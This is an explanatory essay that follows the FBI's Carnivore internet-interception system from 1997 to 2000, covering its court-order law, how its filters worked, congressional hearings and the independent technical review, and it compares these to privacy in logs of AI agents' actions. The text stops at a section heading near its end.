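# From Carnivore to AI agents: can network monitoring that is promised to be narrow stay narrow?

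## Wiretap orders, network traffic and three ways to limit monitoring

Network monitoring means copying data as it travels between computers and examining the copies. Police do it under court order to gather evidence, intelligence agencies do it to follow foreign targets, and companies do it to protect and repair their own systems. Operators often promise narrow monitoring, meaning that their equipment will receive everything that passes a certain point but they will keep only what a court order, law or contract covers. The FBI made such a promise about Carnivore, a device it used from the late 1990s to intercept internet traffic. Companies now make comparable promises about their records of what AI agents do on networks. What ensures that operators keep these promises?

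### Packets and taps

A computer sending a message over the internet cuts it into packets, small units of data that each have a header and a body. The header holds the numerical addresses (IP addresses) of the sending and receiving machines, and the body holds a slice of the content. An internet service provider (ISP) connects customers to the internet and carries their traffic. Packets from many customers share the same cables inside its network, so a piece of one household's email may travel directly behind a piece of a neighbor's web page.

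A network tap is a device spliced into such a cable. *Independent Technical Review of the Carnivore System* (Smith, Crider and colleagues, 2000), a study commissioned by the Department of Justice, described a tap that passed traffic along as an ordinary cable would and sent a listening computer a copy of the traffic flowing in each direction. The wiring prevented that computer from transmitting anything back. A tap of this kind copies all the traffic, and software on the listening computer then compares each packet with a set of criteria and either writes it to disk or drops it.

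The software has to examine strangers' packets to find the target's. Sometimes it only needs to read the header. But many ISPs assign a customer an IP address for one session and then give it to somebody else, so the software also has to watch for the messages that assign and withdraw addresses. If it misses the target's sign-off, it may keep recording the address after it passes to another customer, which Smith and colleagues thought conceivable. Searching by email address is harder because an email's "to" and "from" lines travel in the body of the packets, so the software has to look inside other people's mail packets to find the target's.

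Investigators can reduce the amount of other people's traffic that passes through a tap by placing it on the smallest branch of the network that carries all of the target's traffic, but they usually cannot exclude other people's traffic entirely. The case for filtered monitoring therefore depends on the difference between examining a packet and recording it. When the software checks a packet and drops it, the packet is never saved to disk and no person reads it.

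### Two kinds of court order

US law treats the content of a communication differently from the addresses on it. A wiretap order lets investigators intercept content. Congress set the terms for criminal cases in Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, which it extended to electronic communications in 1986. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, a judge must find probable cause to believe that someone is committing a qualifying crime, that the interception will pick up particular communications about that crime, and that the line or place is connected to the crime or the suspect. Investigators must also have tried ordinary methods, or explain why those would probably fail or be too dangerous.

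A wiretap order must identify the suspect (if known), the facility, the type of communication and the offense, and it must direct agents to minimize intercepting communications it does not cover. It lasts at most thirty days, though a judge can renew it. When it expires, the judge has the recordings sealed, and the government must keep them for at least ten years. For foreign intelligence, a special court issues comparable orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which must also specify minimization procedures.

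Email gets somewhat less protection than speech. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance Manual* (2005), prosecutors could seek an order to intercept email when investigating any federal felony, but could seek one to tap a telephone only for offenses on a fixed list. If agents intercept a defendant's phone calls in breach of Title III, the defendant can ask the court to exclude the recordings. Title III gives no such right for email, so the defendant has to show that the interception violated the Constitution. A person whose email agents wrongly intercepted can still sue for damages.

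A pen/trap order allows the collection of addressing information only. The name comes from two telephone devices. A pen register recorded the numbers dialed from a line, and a trap and trace device recorded the numbers of incoming calls. The U.S. Code's definition of a pen register now covers "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" and excludes content. A pen/trap order is much easier to get than a wiretap order. Under the U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2024), a government attorney certifies that the information is relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation, and the court must then issue the order without weighing the evidence behind the certification. The order lasts up to sixty days and is renewable.

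In exchange, the agency must use technology "reasonably available to it" that keeps content out of the record. On a plain reading, an agency that has a precise filter must use it, but the duty is weaker for an agency without one. Since 2001, an agency that installs its own pen/trap device on a public packet network must also document who installed it, who accessed it and when, how they configured it and what it collected. The agency must give the court that record under seal within thirty days after the order ends.

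On the telephone network, the equipment itself partly separated addresses from content. Older pen registers, as Smith and colleagues explained, detected only dial pulses or tones, so a wrong setting could not make one record a conversation. Digital exchanges later moved the dialing data onto a separate channel, and a device on that channel had no access to speech. Packets carry addresses and content together, so only correct programming makes a monitoring device discard the content that a pen/trap order forbids it to collect.

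In 2000, the reviewers also doubted that the pen/trap statute clearly applied to electronic communications. Congress removed much of that doubt in October 2001 by adding routing and addressing information to the statute. An order with a low legal threshold can therefore authorize connecting a shared link to equipment that can record content.

### Minimization on the telephone

Minimization is the legal duty to limit the interception, keeping or use of communications that an order does not cover. In telephone wiretaps, the phone company gave agents access to the target's line, and the agents minimized by listening as they recorded. They switched the equipment off when the conversation strayed outside the order, and switched it on again from time to time to check whether the subject had changed.

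The Department of Justice's sample instructions set time limits for agents listening to calls. Agents could listen for up to two minutes to learn whether the suspect was on the line, and had to wait at least a minute between checks. If the suspect was talking, they usually had about two minutes to decide whether the conversation concerned a crime. Special rules covered conversations with lawyers, clergy, doctors and spouses. The agents had to record everything they listened to, log each call, note why they had stopped listening and initial the entry.

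Under these rules, a conversation was not recorded unless an agent was listening. If an agent stopped listening two minutes into a family call, later investigators could not recover the rest.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Scott v. United States* (1978) suggested that courts would not enforce the duty to minimize very strictly. In January 1970, federal agents tapped a Washington, D.C., telephone registered to Geneva Jenkins in a narcotics investigation. Their order required them to minimize and to report to the judge every five days. According to an earlier Supreme Court opinion in the same case, they recorded all 384 calls completed over the next thirty days and never told the judge that they were taking no steps to minimize. About 40 percent of the calls concerned narcotics. The others included wrong numbers, calls to a recorded weather message and seven conversations between Jenkins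 and her mother. The agent in charge testified that the only effective step they had taken was to disconnect when they found the tap was on the wrong line.

The trial judge twice excluded the evidence, and an appeals court twice reversed him. The Supreme Court sided with the appeals court, 7–2. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that each interception had to be objectively reasonable given what the agents knew at the time, and that it did not matter whether they had tried to comply. He gave little weight to the percentage of irrelevant calls because many calls ended before anyone could have judged them, the suspected conspiracy was large, and agents at the start of a tap may need to hear everything to learn which kinds of call are innocent. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, objected that Congress wanted agents to use their judgment during the tap, and that the majority had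 instead accepted a reconstruction by government lawyers. He argued that nobody could now work out how many calls the agents would have skipped if they had tried.

The majority's point about short calls was reasonable. But as Brennan pointed out, agents who made no effort to limit their monitoring could still comply if a court later found the results reasonable. Courts could still exclude recordings that no reasonable agent would have made. Otherwise, training and written instructions probably did more to enforce the limit than the threat of losing evidence. The reports to the judge did not help much either. The agents filed them on time, but the failure came to light only at the hearings before trial.

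An agent intercepting email has no conversation to stop listening to. By 2005 the Department of Justice was advising prosecutors that email had to be minimized after it was recorded, which shifted the duty from the moment of capture to the handling of stored data.

### Capture, retention and use

Rules can keep monitoring narrow at different stages. A capture limit restricts what is recorded, a retention limit restricts how long the recorded data are kept, and a use limit restricts who may search them and for what purpose. Traditional telephone minimization was mainly a capture limit, while sealing a recording is a use limit.

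Suppose a wiretap order covers email to and from adam@mailserve.com, an address Smith and colleagues used as an example. Beth, who is not suspected of anything, writes to Adam about his sister's illness, while Carol, another customer of the same ISP, writes to Dan. The filter has to examine the addresses on both messages, then drops Carol's message and records Beth's. The capture limit has worked as designed, but the government has still stored a private note about an illness, because a matching address does not show whether a message concerns a crime.

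Monitoring can also be limited by restricting what is retained. Under the FBI practice that the reviewers described in 2000, an agent went through the intercepted mail, immediately deleted whatever was irrelevant and kept no copy. Beth's note would then be gone from the case file. But the original disk, with her note still on it, went into sealed storage, where Title III requires it to stay for at least ten years so that a court can check what the agents took against an unaltered original. The FBI could therefore truthfully say that it deleted irrelevant messages from its case files while those messages remained in storage.

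During that decade, Beth's privacy depends on the use limit. If an agent on another case copied her note into a database and searched it for the sister's name, the use limit would have failed even though the filter had worked correctly. Smith and colleagues knew of no check on how thoroughly agents carried out the deletion, and they noted that the sealed disk was not tamper-proof. So this part of the protection depended largely on how the people handling the data behaved.

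Other arrangements fail in different ways. An agency might record the whole link, lock the recordings away and let analysts search only for Adam. Storing Carol's message to Dan is over-collection, the recording of data that the order does not cover, but the use limit may still hold, and perhaps nobody ever reads the message. A company might delete all its records after one day but let any employee search them until then, which combines a strict retention limit with hardly any use limit. If investigators had only a pen/trap order for Adam's account, recording Beth's note could be enough to break the capture limit. They would be entitled only to the two email addresses, but a device that stored whole packets would also have stored the news about the sister.

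Loosening a filter affects only future traffic, but loosening a retention or use limit can also affect everything already stored, including data that people sent under the stricter rule. This makes drift, in which an operator captures, keeps or uses more than it first promised, easier once the data exist. A new policy or court order may be enough, without any change to the tap.

### Why an AI agent's traffic is about people

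An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a browser, email or a command line. A person gives it a goal. The model generates a step, software carries out that step with one of the tools and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

Suppose Adam asks an AI agent to move a medical appointment and tell a colleague he will be out. The agent opens his calendar, searches his inbox for the clinic's last message, logs in to the clinic's website and emails the colleague. Each step produces network traffic. The data sent to the model include Adam's instruction and the results of the inbox search. A search for medical messages could easily turn up Beth's note. Beth did not choose to deal with an AI agent and probably does not know that one is involved. A single tool call, the structured request a model makes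 to use a tool, may contain both the colleague's address and the reason for Adam's absence.

An agent log is a stored record of an AI agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls or network connections. Several parties may be able to keep one, including the company that runs the model and the employer that deployed the agent. They can have good reasons, such as checking whether the agent emailed the right person or did something nobody asked for. But a log detailed enough to show this also contains information about Adam's health and what other people wrote to him.

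An AI agent's log can reveal more than a wiretap in one respect. Investigators listening to a phone call had to infer from fragments why somebody was calling, whereas a log that includes inputs will often contain the user's own statement of what he wanted. The log also mixes addresses with content, as network packets do. Keeping only the addresses would better protect Beth and the colleague, but it would leave out most of what a reviewer needs to judge the agent's behavior, because the email the agent wrote is both the agent's conduct and Adam's correspondence.

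## 1997–2000: how Carnivore filtered traffic and what the FBI promised

Before Carnivore, the FBI used commercial "sniffers," programs that network engineers use to record packets when diagnosing faults. These sometimes recorded more than a court order allowed, and agents had to separate out the excess afterwards. In 1997 the FBI began work on its own program, Omnivore, which it later replaced with Carnivore. Carnivore ran under Microsoft Windows on an ordinary PC and was named for its ability to get at the "meat" of a large mass of data. Smith and colleagues reported that the FBI had written it quickly for use in live cases, without a formal development process, because no existing sniffer collected exactly what an order permitted.

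The *Wall Street Journal* reported on Carnivore in July 2000, and House and Senate committees soon held hearings. Donald Kerr, the assistant director in charge of the FBI's laboratory, testified at both.

### What Kerr promised

In his July testimony, *Internet and Data Interception Capabilities Developed by FBI*, Kerr (2000) said that Carnivore stored "only those packets which match a finely defined filter set," which agents programmed to conform to the court order. He said it did not search everybody's messages for words such as "bomb" or "drugs." If the FBI had to put Carnivore at a point on the network where it could not separate the messages covered by the order from the rest, he said, it would record none of them.

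In September, Kerr (2000), in *Carnivore Diagnostic Tool*, asked senators to imagine a huge screen showing 40 million ones and zeros for a single second. If the target's identifying information was among them, he said, Carnivore set aside the target's packets, and everything else was "instantaneously vaporized." According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The "Carnivore" Controversy* (2001), he added in person that the FBI could not retrieve the unrecorded data later. He also said the FBI had used Carnivore about 25 times in two years, always under a court order or with the consent of a participant in the communication.

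Kerr told the Senate that FBI personnel received "simply and only that particular information lawfully authorized by the court order." This combined the claim that Carnivore dropped everything its filters rejected with the claim that the filters matched the court order. The first depended on Carnivore's design, which outsiders could test, but the second depended on the agents who set the filters. No address filter could limit collection that precisely under a wiretap order, because it would also record irrelevant messages such as Beth's.

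Kerr also overstated one of the deterrents. He correctly said that an agent who misused Carnivore risked prosecution, a lawsuit and dismissal. But in his prepared statements to both committees, he also cited the exclusion of illegally obtained evidence, without mentioning that Title III gives defendants no right to have email excluded.

### Why the FBI wanted its own filter

Kerr said the FBI left the work to the ISP, and paid for it, if the ISP could carry out an order fully and securely. Many larger ISPs could copy all the mail to and from one account into a second mailbox for investigators. But this didn't capture instant messages, which some orders also covered, and a small ISP was unlikely to buy interception equipment that it might never use. Smith and colleagues mentioned another motive for using Carnivore that was unrelated to precision. In sensitive national security cases, the FBI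 sometimes worried about how much it would have to tell the ISP.

Kerr had several complaints about commercial sniffers. Under a pen/trap order, they often recorded a message's subject line, which counts as content, along with its addressing information. Most could not pick out one person's outgoing mail, so agents would have had to record everyone's and look through it. They also lost packets when traffic was heavy. They typically worked only with fixed IP addresses, but Kerr estimated that ISPs assigned temporary ones in 98 to 99 percent of cases.

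Smith and colleagues agreed that Carnivore could protect privacy better than commercial sniffers. Kerr's estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because he gave no source and conceded that the FBI could also handle temporary addresses by working with the ISP. His best argument was that if a filter can leave out the subject lines, nobody has to read them to delete them.

### From the cable to the agent's screen

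The one-way tap sent the Carnivore computer a copy of all the traffic on one branch of the ISP's network. A network card normally ignores packets meant for other machines, but the FBI set Carnivore's card to accept them all. The FBI also left out the software needed to communicate over the internet, so Carnivore could only compare packets with its settings and copy those that matched.

The driver, the low-level software that receives data from the network card, filtered the traffic first. It checked features such as each packet's protocol and IP addresses, rejected the packet at the first mismatch, and copied any that passed into a temporary store in memory. The main program then applied the remaining filters to those packets, including the email filters, which required it to track the exchange between two mail computers. It discarded packets that failed and, under a pen/trap order, removed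 content from those that passed. The driver then wrote the result to a removable two-gigabyte disk behind a locked panel, to which only FBI personnel had keys.

The computer had no keyboard or screen. Agents controlled it from their own offices over a dedicated phone line, using a commercial remote-access program, several passwords and a matching electronic key. They could start and stop recording and download the files without waiting for someone to collect the disk. Changing the filters took an additional password, which the agent investigating the case did not need to know. Anyone with all the credentials could widen the filter over the phone line without telling the ISP's staff.

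Carnivore recorded individual packets. A program called Packeteer reassembled them into sessions, which are continuous exchanges between two computers. Another program, CoolMiner, displayed the results as emails or web pages, or as a list of addresses if the order allowed nothing more. An agent could set CoolMiner to show only web traffic, for example, but this did not change what Carnivore had already recorded.

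The FBI also had specially trained technical agents, rather than the investigators who read the data, install and configure the device. By FBI practice, these agents did not receive the intercepted data. The FBI kept every Carnivore unit at its laboratory in Quantico, Virginia, sent one out for a particular case and took it back when the order expired. This was manageable with about a dozen uses a year. But no statute required central storage or headquarters approval, and Smith and colleagues warned that the risk of misuse might increase significantly if the FBI used Carnivore more widely.

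### How the filters combined

Agents used a single settings screen to choose what Carnivore recorded. For each of three basic protocols, they selected "full," which recorded entire packets, "pen," which recorded addressing information, or "none." The initial setting was "none," so a newly installed Carnivore recorded nothing. The most important protocol was TCP, which carries email and web pages. If an agent selected "full" for TCP and entered nothing else, Carnivore recorded all the TCP traffic on the link. Each filter the agent then added reduced what Carnivore recorded.

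The agent could enter a fixed IP address or any range of addresses, even one that covered every possible address. For a customer with a temporary address, the agent entered the customer's log-on name or the hardware number of the customer's computer, and Carnivore waited for the message in which the ISP assigned an address. If the target was already online, Carnivore recorded nothing until the next such message. The screen had a box for the target's current address that should have solved this problem, but the software ignored it.

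Agents could also filter by port, a number that indicates which service a packet belongs to. Port 25 was for sending mail, port 110 for collecting it and port 80 for web pages. Agents could enter an email address, the user name of a mailbox or a string of text to search for. Carnivore could find mail that a target read on a website such as Hotmail, by searching web traffic for the text that the target's browser sent when logging in.

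Carnivore combined its filters in different ways, so a packet did not always have to pass every filter the agent had filled in. The fixed and temporary IP filters were alternatives, and a packet that matched either one went on to the next check. If the agent set both an IP filter and an email filter, a packet had to match both. A text filter normally narrowed the other filters too, but Carnivore ignored it if the agent had also specified an email account. For example, a judge might have allowed the FBI to record only those of Adam's emails that mentioned a certain company. An agent who entered Adam's address and the company's name would have recorded all of Adam's email.

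### An order for adam@mailserve.com

The simpler wiretap order from the previous section covers all email to and from adam@mailserve.com. The agent selects full mode for TCP, chooses the two mail ports and types Adam's address into the email field. The agent leaves the IP field empty because the order does not name a particular computer. Carnivore then examines all the mail on the link, records Beth's note to Adam and discards Carol's message to Dan. The table shows how the email and IP fields change the result, following the rules that Smith and colleagues described.

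| IP field | Email field | What Carnivore records from the mail ports |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Adam's address | Adam's email, whichever computer he uses |
| Adam's computer | Adam's address | Adam's email, but only to or from that computer |
| Adam's computer | Empty | All email to or from that computer, including other people's accounts |
| Empty | Empty | Every customer's email on that link |

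An empty field therefore meant "anyone." In the first row, this was what the court had authorized, but in the last row, an empty field would have turned a wiretap on one person into a recording of everybody's mail, including Carol's. Kerr had said that Carnivore would let messages pass if it could not tell them apart, which was true while it waited for a temporary address but not when an agent forgot to fill in a field.

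The wiretap order could also be unclear. Smith and colleagues learned of one case in which the FBI asked prosecutors to get a new order because agents were not sure how to translate the first one into settings. This was responsible, but it depended on someone noticing the ambiguity.

With a pen/trap order, the agent would select pen mode. As Beth's note passed, Carnivore would keep the packets in which the mail computers exchanged her address and Adam's. It would replace the text of the note, including the subject line, with Xs, which let CoolMiner report how much data had passed. Anyone who opened the raw file could count the Xs to find the length of Beth's subject line. For web browsing, pen mode kept the numerical addresses of the computers involved but not the pages.

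Carnivore decided whether to save or drop each packet before it checked the next, and it could not recover a packet it had dropped. One option made it record the rest of a session once a chosen word appeared. If a message took up ten packets and the word came in the ninth, Carnivore saved only the last two.

Discarding packets was the strongest part of the FBI's promise, because the people whose packets Carnivore discarded did not have to trust anyone to behave well afterwards. Kerr also argued that recording everything was impractical because the disks would fill within minutes. But discarding packets also gave agents a reason to set the filter broadly when unsure, since they could delete surplus mail later, while too narrow a filter might destroy evidence they needed.

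### EarthLink's challenge

In December 1999, the government served an ISP with a pen/trap order for the addresses on one customer's email and asked to install software on the ISP's network. The ISP's lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, described the dispute in April 2000 in testimony printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2000). The court's ruling in the dispute was under seal and he did not name his client, but the American Civil Liberties Union identified it as EarthLink in testimony that July (ACLU 2000).

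EarthLink's policy was to cooperate with such orders. But it was not sure the software would collect only addresses, and it could be liable to its customers if it handed over more than the order covered. Computerworld's *EarthLink* reported that the company also feared the FBI would be able to monitor all the traffic on its network. EarthLink asked a federal magistrate to cancel the order.

Corn-Revere argued that courts had read the pen/trap statute literally when police tried to apply it to other new technology. Courts had refused, for instance, to extend it to duplicate pagers or to devices that picked up the numbers of cellular phones. A traditional pen register was attached to one subscriber's line, but EarthLink would have to connect this software to equipment that carried many subscribers' traffic.

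The magistrate upheld the order on February 4, 2000. According to Corn-Revere, the magistrate did so reluctantly, saying that Congress did not appear to have had this use in mind and that the order did not fit the statute's literal words. He accepted it because the government would get the "functional" equivalent of a telephone number. Kerr apparently meant the same ruling when he told the Senate about the only legal challenge to Carnivore. He said the court had found the collection no more intrusive than a conventional pen register, and he mentioned no doubts. The two accounts are compatible, but they came from opposing sides, and the seal kept the public from checking either.

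EarthLink and the government later agreed on an arrangement that Corn-Revere thought protected subscribers reasonably well. He also praised the prosecutor and the U.S. Marshals Service for respecting privacy, but it bothered him that they had needed to improvise. Another ISP that received the same kind of order could not read the ruling to find out what the software had to exclude. At the time, the Justice Department was telling Congress that the statute already covered ISPs, while also asking Congress to clarify it.

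Some critics feared that Carnivore could damage a network as well as spy on it. Kerr denied earlier congressional testimony that it had crashed one ISP's system. He said the system had only slowed down, and that the ISP's technicians had caused the slowdown by making programming changes on their own initiative. Smith and colleagues found that the one-way tap should not cause problems, but that an ISP might have to change its network to suit Carnivore, for example by switching to a version of the log-on protocol that Carnivore could read.

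### The hearings of 2000

At the House hearing on July 24, members of both parties challenged the FBI's assurances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI's 'Carnivore' E-Mail Tool Chewed Up by Lawmakers*. The ACLU testified that Congress had never authorized a wiretap that gave the government access to everyone's communications in order to find one person's. In *"Carnivore" and the Fourth Amendment*, the Justice Department's witness, Di Gregory (2000), disagreed about the device's purpose and spoke of its role in protecting privacy from unwarranted government intrusion.

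Carnivore did examine innocent people's packets, as the ACLU objected, but an ISP that filtered a shared link for the government would have to do the same. The objection alone therefore does not show that Carnivore was worse than the alternatives. Senator Patrick Leahy, who had sponsored the 1986 law that extended wiretap rules to email, accepted at the September hearing that the FBI had to sift through other customers' traffic to find a suspect's. He called this "cold comfort" to those customers, but he still preferred the FBI's device to a law that would force every ISP to build its own.

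A better objection was that the FBI controlled the filter. On the day of the July hearing, Barry Steinhardt, the ACLU's associate director, said in a press release that the FBI was asking for power on the basis of an "unsupervised promise" (ACLU, 2000). Davidson (2000), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the House in *Carnivore's Challenge to Privacy and Security Online* that the device created new threats to privacy and security, and that the laws governing it were out of date. In September his colleague Dempsey (2000), in *Testimony of James X. Dempsey*, objected to a "black box" that the FBI controlled inside an ISP's network. He wanted the FBI to give ISPs the technology and its source code so that they could do the filtering themselves.

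Wiretap orders had more supervision than Steinhardt's word "unsupervised" suggested. Kerr pointed out that judges usually required progress reports every seven to ten days, and that Carnivore saved a copy of its filter settings with the data, which a court or defense lawyer could later inspect. The saved settings could show whether an agent had left the email field empty, but the outside reviewers would later find that they couldn't show which agent had done it. Steinhardt's description fit pen/trap orders better. Leahy said that judges were "no more than rubber stamps" for these, and he had introduced a bill that would let them ask for the reasons.

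The ISP was the only outside party on the premises while Carnivore was running, but the FBI kept the ISP's staff away from the machine. The FBI had good reason to do this, because anyone with access might have tampered with the evidence or read it. However, it also meant that nobody outside the FBI could check the settings during use. Dempsey's proposal would have solved that problem, but it would have required trusting thousands of companies to filter accurately and keep investigations secret.

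Congress did not stop the program. After the July hearing, an FBI spokesman noted that even the subcommittee's sharpest critics had not suggested shelving it (Nextgov, *Carnivore to be put to privacy test*, 2000). The subcommittee instead agreed that outside experts should study the device. Kerr told the Senate in September that he expected them to give it "a clean bill of health."

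## 2000–2002: tests and failures of the filter

The study of Carnivore found problems, though Kerr had expected it to find none. The Justice Department had invited universities and companies to bid for the work. Eleven organizations responded, and the department chose the IIT Research Institute, which worked with the Chicago-Kent College of Law. The department would see the report before the public, but the institute accepted no limits on its methods and secured the right to keep copies even if the department declared the findings sensitive. The institute finished a draft on November 17, 2000, and the final report on December 8.

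The department asked four questions. Did Carnivore give investigators all the information a court order allowed, and nothing else? Did it endanger the ISP's network? Could anyone, inside or outside the FBI, use it to obtain communications without authorization, on purpose or by accident? Were the safeguards, including audit functions, in proportion to the risks? Smith and colleagues did not try to judge whether this kind of surveillance was constitutional, or whether the public could trust agents to follow procedures.

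### Reading the code

The reviewers read the source code of version 1.3.4, the version then in use, mostly by hand. It came to about 20,700 lines, excluding the user interface and comments. They found no hidden functions, and added that the FBI had little reason to hide any because the advertised ones were already enough for unauthorized surveillance.

The FBI supplied the source code and the working program separately, and the reviewers did not compile the code to check that it produced the program. They had to assume that the code they read was the code agents used. But the source code contained instructions to cut blanked-out content from the record in pen mode, and the program they ran left it in. They ran out of time to find out whether this was a bug, a design change or their own misreading. A difference between the source code and the program would also explain it.

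### Thirteen tests

Smith and colleagues tested Carnivore on a small network they built in their laboratory. One target, "Mary Doe," used a desktop computer with a fixed IP address. Another, "John Doe," used a laptop with a temporary address, and other computers represented innocent bystanders. The first five tests imitated typical court orders. In the other eight, the researchers explored what else Carnivore could do.

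Test 1 simulated a pen/trap order for Mary's email. The reviewers selected pen mode, chose the two mail ports and entered her address. Carnivore recorded no subject lines or message text, but it also failed to record the addresses on mail that Mary collected from her mailbox. It picked up a message from John to Mary only because John was on the same part of the network, so his message crossed the tap as he sent it. If someone elsewhere had written to her, an agent would have learned only that she had logged in and collected something. The reviewers marked the test as failed and wrote that pen mode was not very useful for email.

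The reviewers also sent two messages to check the Xs that Carnivore wrote over the content. A subject line of 17 characters produced 18 Xs, and one of 29 produced 30, so the Xs revealed the length. The reviewers thought the length of a whole message might be comparable to the length of a phone call, which investigators could already record under a pen/trap order, but they knew of no telephone equivalent to the length of a subject line.

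Test 4 imitated a wiretap order for everything to and from Mary's desktop. The reviewers selected full mode and entered her IP address, and Carnivore recorded her email, web browsing and file transfers, but none of the laptop's traffic. In test 5, the order covered only Mary's email. The reviewers entered her email address and mailbox name and left the IP field empty, and Carnivore recorded the full content of her mail and nobody else's. Carnivore passed both tests, and they are the best evidence for Kerr's claims. They showed that the filter separated one person's traffic from another's when the order was clear and the settings were right, at least on a small network where a few people sent a few messages.

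In test 9, the reviewers selected full mode for TCP and filled in nothing else. Mary and John each sent email, downloaded a file and browsed the web, and Carnivore recorded all of this TCP traffic. The reviewers marked the test as passed because they had expected this result.

The reviewers treated test 12 too lightly. Its imaginary order covered only Mary's emails containing the word "Planning," but Carnivore ignored the text filter and recorded her other emails too. The reviewers marked the test as failed but did not count it as over-collection, because the FBI's developers already knew that the feature did not work. They wrote that the FBI could not have used Carnivore for such an order. That was true, but the settings screen accepted both entries without a warning, so an agent who did not know that the text filter was broken could have tried.

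In other tests, Carnivore recorded too little. It missed mail that Mary sent under an alias. After a power failure, it lost data it had already collected and sometimes did not start recording again. The reviewers thought the FBI had generally designed Carnivore to err by recording too little rather than too much.

### What the reviewers concluded

On the first question, Smith and colleagues mostly sided with the FBI. They concluded that when agents used Carnivore in accordance with a wiretap order, it gave them no more than the order permitted. The only over-collection they reported in any test was of field lengths in pen mode. The condition that agents follow the order is important because Smith and colleagues had no data on how often agents got the settings right. Their tests showed only that correct settings usually gave a correct result.

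The reviewers were much more critical of the controls on Carnivore's users. Every user shared the same "Administrator" login, which gave them full control of the computer, and Carnivore kept no audit trail of who did what. The separate password for changing the filters added little protection because the FBI had written it into the program file, where the reviewers found it and changed it with a common editing tool. Any user could also have altered the collected data and erased the evidence of the change.

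The software did not check whether the settings made sense or matched the court order. The buttons for full mode and pen mode were next to each other. If an agent had clicked full mode under a pen/trap order, Carnivore would have recorded content without warning the agent. The reviewers still considered such errors unlikely, because several agents, FBI technical advisers and often the ISP's staff had to agree on the settings before recording began. On the fourth question, they therefore concluded that the FBI's procedures seemed sound, but that Carnivore's own protections, especially its audit functions, did not match the risks.

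The table sets the main weaknesses beside the changes they recommended.

| Weakness | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| One program offered pen mode and full mode, and pen mode revealed field lengths | Make separate versions, and have the pen version keep only addresses and a time stamp |
| All users shared one login, with no audit trail | Give each agent a login, and log who set, started, stopped or retrieved each collection |
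| The software accepted a full TCP recording with no other filter | Refuse to record without at least one filter, and make agents set each filter or explicitly turn it off |
| The filter settings were in a separate file, linked to the data only by file name | Store the settings with the data, and add a cryptographic checksum that reveals later changes |

If the software had only blocked recording when no filter was set, an agent could still have recorded every customer's mail by choosing the mail ports and leaving the email field empty, because the reviewers counted a port number as a filter. Requiring the agent to turn off the email filter explicitly was the better safeguard, because nobody could then leave it off by forgetting it.

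The final report also recommended that the FBI keep Carnivore under federal control and that the Justice Department approve every use of a version that could record content. This recommendation was not on the list in the IIT Research Institute's draft. Smith and colleagues considered the risk of misuse low as long as a small, well-trained group handled every case, but no statute guaranteed that. "The rules can be rewritten, and the centralization can diminish," they warned. The controls around Carnivore could therefore weaken without any change to the filter they had tested.

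### The experts' reply

In September 2000, the Justice Department's chief scientist had asked five computer scientists which technical problems a review should examine. They were Steven Bellovin and Matt Blaze of AT&T Laboratories, David Farber of the University of Pennsylvania, Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International, and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University. After reading the draft review, they replied on December 3 with *Comments on the Carnivore System Technical Review* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2000). They praised the department's openness and called the study a good-faith effort, but they thought the analysis was too limited to show that Carnivore was correct, safe or always within the law.

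One of their main complaints was that nobody had searched systematically for bugs. The reviewers had not even looked for buffer overflows, a common error in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold, and which attackers often exploit. Smith and colleagues admitted this. Because version 2.0 was already in early testing, they preferred to spend their time on problems that would probably affect both versions. This was a sensible way to use a small budget, but it left the version that agents were using without a thorough check.

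Bellovin and colleagues also objected that the reviewers had not tested RADIUS, one of the two methods by which Carnivore learned which temporary address an ISP had given a customer. Equipment makers had each added variations to RADIUS, so software that worked at one ISP could fail at another. Bellovin's group had heard a rumor that RADIUS had caused the trouble at EarthLink. The omission mattered because, by Kerr's own estimate, nearly all cases involved temporary addresses. If Carnivore misread a RADIUS message, it could follow the wrong customer.

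They thought pen mode revealed more than the reviewers had realized. Web pages and images often have distinctive sizes, so the amount of data a target downloads from a site can show which page the target read. A pen/trap order does not authorize investigators to learn that. Carnivore also kept a whole packet if it contained the command that names an email's sender, even though the packet might also hold part of the message.

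Other objections concerned safeguards that relied on people. Under FBI practice, the investigator on the case deleted irrelevant mail, which meant reading mail that the order did not cover. The experts thought this undermined the FBI's separation of technical agents from investigators. They doubted that ISP staff could act as a check, because an ISP had no way to verify what agents had entered. Judicial oversight did not reassure them much either, and they cited a recent wiretap scandal in Los Angeles.

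The experts urged the department to consider publishing the source code, since no single review could find every problem and each new version would make the last review less relevant. Smith and colleagues also wanted the FBI to work toward publication, but thought it might have legitimate reasons to wait, because some of the code belonged to outside companies and criminals could exploit known weaknesses to avoid surveillance. The final report came out five days after the experts' letter and took up at least one of their suggestions, to replace a simpler checksum with a cryptographic one, but RADIUS remained untested.

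The experts had the better argument about what the tests could prove. In the laboratory, the filter worked in simple cases with standard equipment. But the FBI had admitted to the reviewers that an earlier version mishandled email when computers sent several commands at once. Errors like that arise from the variety of real networks, which a small test network cannot reproduce.

### Did Carnivore collect everything by default?

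Smith and colleagues wrote in the IIT Research Institute's final report that Carnivore accepted no packets on its default settings. Bellovin and colleagues had read this statement in the draft, but they wrote that "the default is to collect everything" and that an agent configured Carnivore by telling it what to exclude. The ACLU took test 9 to show the same thing.

The disagreement comes from treating the protocol settings and the filters as the same kind of setting. The protocol settings started at "none," so the ACLU was wrong about the initial configuration. But the filters started empty, so the experts' description was accurate once an agent selected "full" for TCP. Smith and colleagues made the same point in their recommendations, writing that the default was "always not to filter."

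An agent who switched Carnivore on but forgot a filter would have recorded other people's traffic, and might not have noticed until somebody looked at the data. Forgetting to switch Carnivore on would have lost evidence, which the agent would soon have noticed.

### The June 2000 memo

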